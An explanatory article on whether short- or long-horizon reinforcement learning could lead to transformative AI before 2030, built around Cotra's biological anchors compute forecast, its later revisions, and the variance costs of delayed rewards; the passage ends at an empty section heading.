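# Short-horizon and long-horizon reinforcement learning as routes to transformative AI before 2030

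## What short-horizon and long-horizon reinforcement learning are

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by letting it act and then making the actions that earned a reward more likely. AI developers now use it extensively on language models, with tasks ranging from sums with known answers that take seconds to software and research projects that take hours. In short-horizon RL, the model gets feedback within seconds or minutes of work. Long-horizon RL uses tasks that take hours or more, with most of the reward at the end. Forecasters disagree about whether short-horizon RL, long-horizon RL or some other method would lead to transformative AI, and about whether that could happen before 2030.

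Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this as economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the system works internally or how it is trained, and the dispute is about the training.

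### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each next one. Feedback is immediate and plentiful because the text contains the correct answer to every prediction. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that pre-training reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue text, but it does not yet complete tasks.

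RL comes afterwards. An action is now a token the model writes or, when the model works as an agent, a command such as editing a file or running a program. An episode (many papers say "rollout") is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the final reward. The reward is a number. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program's tests. Other rewards come from human ratings, or from a second model trained to predict those ratings.

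A common method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two pass the tests and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0, for an average of 0.25. Before any rescaling, the algorithm raises the probability of every action in the passing attempts with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of every action in the failures with a weight of 0.25. But a passing attempt may contain a blunder that the model later repaired, and a failing one may be excellent until its last line. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward is called credit assignment, and this method does very little of it. It relies on blunders appearing more often in failures than in successes over a great many attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

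This recipe is model-free, meaning that no part of the system predicts how the environment will respond, and the reward only adjusts how the model tends to act. Model-based RL adds such a predictor, either supplied by the designers or learned from experience, and uses it to compare possible courses of action before taking one. (The "model" in these two terms is a model of the environment, although the field also calls every neural network a model.) The best-known examples of model-based RL are DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero, which was given the rules of the game to plan with, and MuZero, which learned its own model of what its moves would lead to.

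### Four quantities called "horizon"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from one word, which people use for four different quantities.

The training horizon is how long after an action the feedback used to train it arrives. Developers control it partly through when they give rewards and partly through discounting. In the standard formulation the algorithm credits an action at step *t* with the return

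G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where each *r* is a reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward 1,000 steps later for practically nothing. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, turn the discount factor into a horizon of *h* steps through the relation γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), which makes γ = 0.99 a horizon of 199 steps. Setting γ to 1 switches discounting off. If the only reward then comes at the end, the return is the same for the first token as for the last, as Wang and colleagues show, and the training horizon stretches over the whole episode.

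Episode length is how much the model does in one attempt, which for a language model means how many tokens it reads and writes. The training horizon can be shorter than the episode but not longer. According to Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 learned to play well with a training horizon of only about two minutes, though a typical game lasted about 20. It succeeded largely because its fast combat tactics made up for a mediocre grasp of whole-game strategy.

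Effective horizon length is Cotra's term, from a forecast that estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model by comparison with biological systems such as the human brain. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her report's definition, which is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds, each roughly a second of thinking or reading at human pace. The effective horizon is longer when rewards are delayed, rare or noisy, and when very important situations seldom occur. Two tasks with the same delay can therefore have very different effective horizons. Hilton and colleagues specify that their *h* measures only the delay. In Cotra's forecast, the data and hence the computation needed for training scale in proportion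 to the effective horizon.

The task time horizon measures what a finished model can do and doesn't directly describe how it was trained. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) measures it as the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR warns against the common reading of it as the time an AI system can work unattended, because models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

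These measures can differ widely for the same task. Suppose a developer trains a model on coding exercises that would each take a programmer ten minutes. The model finishes an exercise in perhaps one minute, writing 5,000 tokens, and then the tests run. The training horizon is at most that minute, and the episode length is 5,000 tokens. The effective horizon depends instead on how often the model passes and how reliable the tests are. It stays near the length of an exercise if the model passes about half the exercises and the tests are reliable, but it is far longer if the model passes only one in a thousand.

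Suppose an evaluator then gives the finished model a five-hour job, such as tracing and repairing a fault in an unfamiliar code base. The model may well complete it, because much of the job consists of skills the model learned from the exercises: reading a function, forming a guess, making an edit, running the tests and reading the error. The tests provide feedback during the work, and the pre-training text includes many accounts of how people organise longer jobs. A model that completes such jobs half the time has a task time horizon of five hours on this kind of work. That is thirty times the length of its exercises, even though no feedback in its RL training spanned five hours. How often this happens is an empirical question, but it does happen on a smaller scale. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes agents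 that trained on shorter tasks and often handled longer ones with no further training.

Long-horizon RL can also fail to produce a long task time horizon. A developer who trains a model on five-hour jobs may gain little if the model succeeds so rarely that it almost never receives a reward. A model's task time horizon therefore doesn't show whether it was trained with long-horizon RL.

### One software project, three routes

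A booking system for a medical clinic takes a skilled engineer about forty hours to build. It needs a database, a calendar, patient reminders and a rule against double-booking. A developer who wants a model that can build such systems has three broad options.

The first is quick feedback on small pieces. The model practises thousands of fragments, such as writing the function that finds a free slot, repairing a failing test, or adding a field to a form. Each has its own check, and the reward arrives within minutes. The model never practises a whole project, so when a customer asks for one, it does one piece after another until the system is complete. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a model that has learned to write a good next sentence for a half-finished essay. It could produce a long essay by repeating that step, with no training on whole essays. Quick feedback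 can also take distant consequences into account. A human reviewer who knows which database designs cause trouble later can mark a bad one down immediately. Cotra compares this kind of feedback to parents approving of tooth-brushing long before its benefits appear.

The weakness of short-horizon training is that its small checks can miss mistakes. Suppose the model chooses a database layout that works at first but makes the double-booking rule almost impossible to write three days later. If no reviewer catches the problem, every early fragment still passes its test, and training rewards the bad choice.

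Long-horizon RL closes that gap by training on the whole project. The model builds the entire system from an empty folder, and the acceptance tests run only at the end, yielding a single reward. A bad layout now lowers the expected reward, because projects built on it fail more often. But when a project fails, the penalty falls on all of the thousands of actions in the episode, most of which didn't cause the failure, and each reward takes a whole project's worth of computation and time. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, reports that a full task sometimes takes more than 12 hours and describes end-to-end RL as infeasible at that length.

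In the model-based approach, the system learns to predict the consequences of its choices. Before it commits to a database layout, it predicts which later features each of several layouts would make easy, which tests would probably fail, and how much rewriting the double-booking rule would need. It compares these predictions, picks the best layout, and then trains itself to favour that choice straight away next time. It can therefore reject the bad layout before anyone has spent three days on it. This approach depends on good predictions, which are harder to make here than in chess, where a program can have the exact rules, because nobody has such rules for how a half-built program, its users and a clinic's receptionists will behave.

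This third route overlaps with the first. Cotra lists the method behind AlphaZero and MuZero among the ways to shorten an effective horizon. The system combines many short steps of reasoning into one considered decision, and the network then learns to imitate that decision directly. Someone who expects AlphaZero-like methods to prevail may therefore agree with the advocates of short-horizon training about feedback but disagree with them about planning.

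Real training mixes the two routes. Every large language model begins with pre-training, whose horizon is a single token, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch, suggests treating training as a series of phases, each with its own horizon. AI Futures Project once guessed at a split of perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. That was a loose illustration from a time when the best models managed coding tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, not a description of a current system. The boundaries between phases can also be gradual. *KLong*'s training raises the time limit on its tasks in stages, and *h1* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to reason over more steps, starts with short problems and lengthens them. A long episode can also have a short training horizon if the developer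 scores it at checkpoints and uses each score to train only the stretch of work before it.

### What "dominate" can mean

Developers use several kinds of training at once, so forecasters tend to ask which kind will dominate. A kind of training could dominate in at least three senses. It could use most of the compute, it could cause most of the gain in capability, or it could be necessary for the model to reach the goal, however small its share of the compute or the gain.

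These can differ. For example, a developer might train a model on 1,000 ten-minute exercises and ten forty-hour projects, each to build a booking system, with compute proportional to hours of work. The exercises would take about 167 hours and the projects 400, so the projects would make up less than 1% of the episodes but use about 70% of the compute. The compute share doesn't show how much the model learned from the projects. The exercises might teach it nearly everything it knows about programming, while the projects add only the habit of checking early decisions against later needs. Yet the model may need that habit to deliver a booking system.

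Cotra reports hearing both positions from other forecasters. Some expect short-horizon training to dominate because they think predicting the next token teaches a model concepts that transfer to almost any skill with very little further training. Others expect long-horizon training to dominate because they think some fraction of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must exercise long-horizon abilities, especially the ability to learn complex new skills over months or years.

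The two camps are partly answering different questions. The first makes a claim about where capability comes from and concludes that the remaining long-horizon training will take little compute. The second holds that some long-horizon training is indispensable, and that even a small share of it greatly increases the compute required. If 1% of the data has a horizon of one subjective year, the average over all the data is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days, even if everything else has a horizon of one second. That takes about 300,000 times the compute of training at one second throughout. One could accept both that short-horizon training supplies most of the concepts and that a little long-horizon training is indispensable, so the main disagreement is over how little would be enough. Cotra began with more sympathy for the long-horizon view and ended very uncertain. She thought differing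 intuitions on this point explained much of why the people she had talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

Cotra told Filan that she used the date when the necessary training compute becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. Her median estimate of that compute, assuming 2020 technology, was about 10^31 arithmetic operations if effective horizons are short and about 10^38 if they are long. Growing budgets and improving chips could not make up this ten-million-fold difference in a few years.

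Long-horizon RL could push transformative AI past 2030 on these grounds only if models need a large amount of it. Developers can leave it out if it is unnecessary, and they can supply the compute if a few hundred long projects are enough. If a model needs far more than that, the compute available by 2030 might fall short. Clock time would then be a further limit, because when an episode lasts a month, a developer gets about twelve successive rounds of feedback in a year, however many copies of the model work in parallel.

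## Compute forecasts that depended on the training horizon

Cotra's biological anchors report quantified the argument about horizons by including the training horizon as a single multiplier in its estimate of the compute required. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty in the part of the forecast to which she gave the most weight.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started her estimate by assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, to allow for artificial designs being cruder than a brain.

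Next she estimated how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, such a model would have. Existing neural networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and she thought a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. From these ranges she chose roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

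The number of parameters then determines the amount of data, through a scaling law, which is an empirical rule for how much data a network of a given size needs. In Cotra's version the number of samples grows as the parameter count to the power of about 0.8, so a model twice as large needs about 74% more samples. The whole calculation is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, K and α come from the scaling law, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per sample.

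With K at 1,700, the figure Cotra uses in a worked example, a model of this size needs about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. If each sample lasts one second, as it roughly does in next-token prediction, training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. This rises to 3.9 × 10^33 FLOP for ten-minute exercises, 1.9 × 10^35 for eight-hour working days, and 2 × 10^38 for year-long projects. The network and the number of samples stay the same, but the model has to keep computing for the full length of each sample. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, even the one-second version would have cost $65 trillion.

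The last step converts the compute requirement into a date. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra describes this step using three trends: better algorithms reduce the FLOP that a transformative model requires, better chips increase the FLOP that a dollar buys, and developers spend more on their largest training runs. She projected that the compute a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. At that rate, better chips alone would take about 25 years to make up a factor of 1,000.

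### The short, medium and long cases

Cotra split the plausible range of horizons into three cases, each covering a factor of 1,000. Within each case, she spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Case | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
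| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |

Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but the stated median and the equal spans are consistent only with a start of 12 days. The median horizon is a million times longer in the long case than in the short one, which accounts for most of the spread in compute. She simulated wide ranges for every input and rounded the resulting compute figures, so multiplying the central values doesn't reproduce them exactly.

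Cotra gave the remaining 35% to other possibilities. These included a 5% chance that training takes roughly as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up, with a generous margin, and a 10% chance that it takes as much as all animal brains used over the course of evolution. She gave another 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

Cotra gave the last 10% to what she called the genome anchor. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that this anchor assumes samples lasting several years but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. With so few parameters, the median requirement falls to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP despite the very long horizon. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design so compact a network. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a hint about how much of a model's learning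 has to be long-horizon. If the information evolution accumulated over lifetimes fits in 750 megabytes, a model may not need much long-horizon learning.

### The case for long horizons

In 2020 Cotra guessed that networks trained on short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do, including customer service and routine programming. For programming she suggested short-horizon RL with verifiable rewards based, for example, on whether the code runs without errors and passes unit tests.

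However, she expected that a transformative model would also need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. A model that replaces workers across the economy has to learn new jobs as it works, and one that speeds up science has to understand ideas that nobody had when its developers collected the training data. The systems of 2020 learned far less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained for 400,000 subjective years to reach a level that professional players reach in a few. The language model GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

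Cotra attributed this gap to stochastic gradient descent, the learning rule developers use to train neural networks. It applies the same simple adjustment after every piece of data, whereas people reason about what a new fact should change. The rule had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use, and she doubted that researchers would soon write a better one by hand. She expected them to rely instead on meta-learning, which uses the simple rule to train a model that develops its own, better way of learning.

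The long horizon comes from the time needed to compare how well models learn. To find out which of two models is better at learning a trade, a developer has to let both of them learn it, so if the trade takes months to learn, every comparison takes months of subjective time. On Cotra's account, the same constraint applied to evolution, which selected animals for their ability to learn over generations that lasted several months or years. She took that generation length as a first guess for the effective horizon of learning to learn.

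She also worked through a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She set the horizon at one subjective hour and assumed a network with 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. That cost would explain why nobody had trained such a model, since the result would not be worth the money.

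For the full-scale version, Cotra imagined many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that last subjective years. The copies would have to run thousands of times a second to finish in a reasonable time, which leaves almost no time for human feedback during an episode. A developer could also keep the ordinary tasks and delay the feedback. The model might spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, on a novel or a proof, and a person would then judge the result.

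The comparison with evolution is weak evidence at best, and Cotra called it a "naive" default. Evolution selected for learning ability only through its effects on survival and reproduction. By contrast, developers can give a model many short learning tasks and measure what it learned from each, and Cotra accepts elsewhere in the report that artificial environments could give much cleaner tests than nature did. The argument therefore shows why the horizon might be long if developers copied evolution's method, but not that they have to copy it.

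### Why the average horizon could be much shorter

Cotra listed several ways to avoid long-horizon training. Human reviewers can reward early steps whose benefits come much later, and a model can combine short steps of reasoning into a long plan. Some skills may also carry over to longer problems on their own. A large network trained on sums with more and more digits would probably learn the rules of arithmetic, because that is the most natural way to get them all right, and could then handle sums much longer than any it had trained on.

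Long-horizon behaviour may also be simple enough for a model to learn from few examples. Cotra imagines an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. The agent gets quick feedback on controlling its body, which is the hard part to learn. Testing whether to keep walking left takes 10,000 steps, but the rule is simple. If the agent needs 999,900 samples of one step and 100 samples of 10,000 steps, the average sample is about two steps long.

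In some jobs, the model doesn't have to be running while the consequences of its decisions play out. A venture capitalist decides on an investment in days or weeks and learns years later whether it was a good one. A developer training a model on such decisions would need to run it only while it was deciding, and could get the outcomes from past records or from a simulation that uses little compute.

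How much this helps depends on how fast the need for data falls as the horizon grows. Cotra's simple formula assumes that a fraction *q* of the data can have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains can have a horizon ten times longer, and so on from one second up to a billion seconds. If *q* is 0.8, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If *q* is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Longer horizons contribute more to the average than shorter ones when *q* is below 0.9. At 0.9, each step up takes ten times as long but needs only a tenth of the data, and the average is about nine seconds. The forecast therefore depends on how well short-horizon skills transfer, which nobody had measured in 2020.

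Cotra gave the medium case the most weight because she thought these methods could plausibly cut a horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short case would require a factor of 100,000 or more. She also expected developers to need time to build the tools, so she considered horizons of a few minutes more achievable in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### A dispute over the weights

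Two other forecasters debated these weights in 2021. One gave the short, medium and long cases 50%, 20% and 10%, while the other gave them 30%, 40% and 10%. As a test, each also reran Cotra's model with all the weight on short horizons. The first got a median date of 2031 and the second got 2041, which was about ten years earlier than the second forecaster's previous result. Both had also made modest changes to other inputs, and those changes alone account for the ten-year gap between the two medians. Changing the horizon weights moved the second forecaster's date by about the same amount.

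The forecaster who put more weight on short horizons thought arguments from evolution had misled people before. In 1900, someone could have pointed to the long evolution of birds and concluded that engineers would need a comparable search to learn how to control an aeroplane. This forecaster also suspected that the human brain has a horizon of about a second, since it updates constantly. The other forecaster replied that this confuses the learner with the task. In their view, a horizon should reflect how hard a task is to learn, because otherwise the model cannot account for a good personal assistant being harder to train than a program that summarises documents.

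As Cotra defines it, the effective horizon depends on both the task and the training method. If developers find a quicker way to score the same task, the horizon falls even though the task is no easier.

The two agreed that a developer could do nearly all the training with next-token prediction and then add a small amount on long tasks at negligible cost. Both gave this as a reason to take the short-horizon case seriously.

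### What Cotra changed in 2022

By 2022, Cotra had moved towards short horizons herself. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she brought her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% probability that it would arrive by 2030.

The main reason was that Cotra had lowered her bar for what a transformative model must do. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in AI research and engineering, because the resulting systems could then do the rest. If people would need ten years to work out how to build an AI scientist, automated AI developers working ten times as fast would need one. A model for a single field can also be smaller than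 a model for every field, and Cotra thought AI research and engineering would require shorter training horizons.

AI research suits short-horizon training unusually well. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on, including software companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. A program also shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and failed experiments that led to it. Cotra therefore no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn new skills efficiently. She still expected AI to gain this ability eventually, but only after coding models with short-horizon training had greatly accelerated AI research.

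Cotra had not concluded that learning to learn took less compute than she had thought. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as translating English sentences into French, but she pointed out that a bilingual person would see that pattern almost immediately, so it involves hardly any learning. She was equally unimpressed by EfficientZero, a model-based RL system that people had cited as learning games at human speed, because it needed a couple of hours to discover facts such as which way a paddle moves, where a person would need perhaps a minute. She would have been persuaded by a model that trained on a range of video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

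Cotra also gave explicit weight to a less compute-intensive possibility she called "GPT-N", in which developers reach transformative AI by scaling up language models and adding a little RL at the end. A language model's typical horizon is about one second, compared with 32 seconds in the short-horizon case. Total compute would be close to that of pre-training alone. Cotra thought the RL stage might need many orders of magnitude less data. The two forecasters had discussed this combination of pre-training and RL the year before.

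New research on scaling, known as the Chinchilla result, pointed to a later date. It found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size rather than to the 0.8 power of its size. Cotra had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so the result raised her estimates of the data and compute needed. Some readers commented that more efficient training should instead make the date earlier, since developers might reach the same ability with a smaller model.

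Another reader objected to the lower bar, arguing that much AI progress comes from very large experiments and that automating the researchers would not make the computers any faster. If that is right, replacing human labour speeds up AI development much less than tenfold, and Cotra's argument for bypassing long-horizon training is weaker.

### What faster growth did to the forecast

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecast with the record, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that it had gone wrong mostly on an input that has nothing to do with horizons. Effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. (Alexander gives 3.6 for the measured growth in raw compute as well, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

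Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress. Alexander estimates that it contributed a factor of 3.0 a year, whereas Cotra assumed 1.3. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She then lowered that rate because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Alexander argues the opposite, that progress is slower on easy tasks because researchers have already made the simple improvements.

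Tom Davidson's later model builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with the measured growth rates and got 2030.

Alexander concludes that the horizon hardly mattered. The low and high estimates roughly cancel, so the case he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same result as the average of all the cases. He adds that the differences between the horizon cases are small on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

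He has a point about the median date, but the chance of transformative AI before 2030 depends on the early end of the range, where the short- and long-horizon cases don't offset each other. Their medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the twelve he mentions. A simple extrapolation converts that gap into years. It starts from the roughly 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and calculates when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians at a constant growth rate.

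| Case | Median requirement | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 10^38 FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

These are not forecasts, because each median is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, Cotra expected growth to slow once spending became very large, and algorithms might improve more slowly for long episodes than they have for next-token prediction. But faster growth cut the gap between the short and long cases from 13 years to 7, so a mistake about horizons now shifts the date by less than it did in 2020. The gap now has 2030 in the middle, so the horizon matters more to whether a median comes within reach before then. Only the short one does at the faster rate, and none of the three does at the slower rate.

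### Do long tasks rule out short horizons?

Alexander also argues that evidence from METR rules out the case with a horizon of seconds. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet AGI has not arrived.

This inference treats a task time horizon as a training horizon. Cotra's short-horizon case limits training samples to at most 17 minutes, but it doesn't limit the length of tasks the model can do after training. The case requires the model to do long tasks, because a system that could only do 30-second jobs would not transform the economy.

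The short case would be doubtful if developers had used the compute it calls for, mostly on training with quick feedback, without producing transformative AI. They haven't used that much yet. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year take GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^29, still some 70 times below the short median. The absence of transformative AI so far counts against the lower part of Cotra's range for the short case, but not against most of it.

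The task lengths may even support the short case. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% task time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though she doesn't take the exact number literally. That is more than 40 times the longest horizon in the short case. If developers trained such models mainly on short feedback, much of what the models learned carries over to long tasks.

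Developers don't publish their exact mix of training, but there is some indirect evidence. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found task time horizons growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this would slow once RL made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. That implies RL was not yet a sizable fraction. This is one analyst's interpretation, not a measurement, but if it is right, it limits how much RL can raise the average horizon in Cotra's framework, which is total experience divided by the number of samples. As long as pre-training uses at least half of the compute, RL can at most double that average, however long its episodes are. If RL uses 20%, it can raise the average by at most a quarter. A model trained that way belongs in the short case, at a horizon of one or two seconds.

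Alexander also thinks AGI is unlikely to need a horizon of years, because most projects don't take years or can be split into shorter pieces. He suggests that the average employee of an AI lab may stay for less than a year, so a succession of people with short horizons already does valuable work. That is a good argument against needing a model that can work on one task for years. But each new employee also spends months learning how the project works, and Cotra's long-horizon case rests on that ability to learn. A 12-hour software task doesn't test it, so even a much longer task time horizon wouldn't show whether a model can acquire the ability from short feedback.

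## Why longer horizons should cost more to train on

Cotra assumed in her forecast that training compute rises in direct proportion to the effective horizon. Researchers have given three reasons to expect long-horizon training to take more compute or time. A delayed reward is a noisier guide to which actions were good, a long episode yields little information for the compute it uses, and a developer has to wait for it to finish. These reasons lead to very different estimates of the increase, and noise alone can cause a much smaller increase than Cotra assumed.

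### Noise from delayed rewards

An RL algorithm estimates from a batch of attempts how to adjust the model's parameters. This estimate, called the gradient, varies from batch to batch because some attempts are luckier than others. The more it varies, the more attempts a developer has to average over to make the same progress. Hilton and colleagues worked out how this variance depends on the training horizon *h* in a simplified case where each step is a separate task, so an action affects only the reward at its own step.

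The algorithm doesn't know that later rewards are irrelevant. It credits the action at step *t* with

A_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … − V

where V is the total it expected. Only r_t carries information about the action, and the later rewards are noise. Subtracting V removes their average, but they still vary around it. The variances of independent rewards add up, so the variance of the noise is

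(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …)·Var(r) = γ²/(1 − γ²)·Var(r)

With γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), this equals ¼·(h + 1/h − 2)·Var(r). It is zero at a horizon of 1, because the algorithm credits each action only with its own reward. At a horizon of 199 (a discount factor of 0.99), it is about 49 times the variance of a single reward. The 1/h term hardly matters at long horizons, so the noise grows roughly in proportion to *h*.

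The variance of the gradient therefore has a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows with the horizon. Averaging over twice as many samples halves the variance, so the number of samples needed to reach a given level of performance has the same form:

samples = a + b·h

Here *a* is the cost of learning the task with immediate feedback, and *b* is the extra cost of each step of delay.

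Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.01. Training then takes 1.01 units at a horizon of 1 and 101 units at a horizon of 10,000, which is 100 times as much. Under direct proportion, it would take 10,000 times as much. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 only about doubles the requirement. Well beyond 100, *a* becomes negligible and each doubling of the horizon nearly doubles the requirement, as Cotra assumed. If each step lasts one subjective second, a year-long horizon would take about 300,000 times as much training as a one-second horizon, instead of 30 million times as much.

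Hilton and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At each step a network saw a random digit and immediately received a reward of 1 for the correct label or 0 for a wrong one. The task doesn't need a long horizon, so they lengthened the horizon artificially by making the algorithm credit each action with later rewards too. For horizons from 1 to 256, they counted how many digits a network had to see before its failure rate fell to 1%. Plotted against the horizon, the counts were close to a straight line with an intercept, although the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. At the shortest horizons the count fell as the horizon grew, which they attributed to poorly chosen training settings.

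On Hilton and colleagues' fitted curves, the compute budget that suits a network of a given size is only about two to five times larger at a horizon of 256 than at 1. (A *b* of 0.01 would make it 3.5 times larger.) They warn against relying on the exact constants, partly because the larger networks didn't train for long enough at long horizons. Even so, the increase is far less than 256-fold.

They also trained networks on a one-against-one version of Dota 2. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits at a horizon of 1. They suggest that the game's longer horizon explains much of this, but the two tasks differ in nearly every other way, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the horizon. They also cite earlier work in which networks needed around 20 times as much training to generate small images as to generate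 text. Both tasks give feedback on every prediction, so large differences can arise without delayed feedback.

Hilton and colleagues speculate that the discount factor only sets an upper limit on the horizon that matters. The compute needed would then depend on how long rewards take to arrive for the skill the agent is currently learning. An agent tends to learn skills with quick feedback first, so training on a long task might take little compute at first and a lot later.

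### When the only reward comes at the end

The digit task leaves out much of what makes a long project hard. A coding agent's early choices affect everything it does later, whereas the digits are independent. The agent may also get only one reward after hours of work. And it may never find a solution, while a network choosing among ten labels soon guesses the right one.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that an attempt at an easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens, while an agent's attempt at a software task can take more than 500,000. Giving every token equal credit works tolerably for short attempts but becomes less informative as attempts get longer.

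When the only reward comes at the end of a task, noise in the gradient still grows with the task's length. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives that the noise grows roughly linearly with the number of turns (exchanges between the model and its tools), because each turn adds a random term to the gradient and the final reward multiplies all of these terms. This growth comes partly from the algorithm, and the paper proposes a method that removes this source of noise by randomly varying the model's parameters instead of its actions. The method doesn't stop successes from becoming rarer as tasks get longer.

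Language models can become unstable in the way this analysis predicts. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning. With standard methods, it improved for hundreds of updates before the gradient surged and its scores collapsed. They attributed this to the usual practice of subtracting the group's average reward, which treats every attempt as equally noisy. Their replacement baseline accounts for the noise an attempt has accumulated up to each token. It kept training stable and matched the results of 32 attempts per problem with only four, cutting token use by over 65%. Better algorithms can therefore considerably reduce the compute needed to train at a given horizon.

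Rare success can make training requirements rise much more steeply with length. Suppose a project succeeds only if every step goes right, and each step has a 99% chance. A project of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, so the model needs about three attempts for each success. A project of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so it needs about 8,500 times as many attempts despite being only ten times as long. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) finds a similar exponential penalty in long reasoning, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of final rewards can grow exponentially with length in agent tasks. Success rates fall less steeply in real projects than in this example, because a model can notice a mistake and repair it.

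Length causes this exponential cost only by lowering the success rate. If each step succeeded 99.93% of the time, the 1,000-step project would succeed about half the time, or once every two attempts on average. Short-horizon training can provide much of that reliability. The cost of long-horizon RL therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned, and a developer who starts with short tasks may find the long ones affordable.

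A model can also learn to estimate its chance of success from intermediate points. It can then learn each stage of a project using the estimate for the next stage, without waiting for the whole project to succeed. *The Variance of Thought* shows that this turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which removes the exponential growth. However, the error in each estimate must be small relative to the estimate itself, so the model has to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance even though both are close to zero.

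### How much information a reward carries

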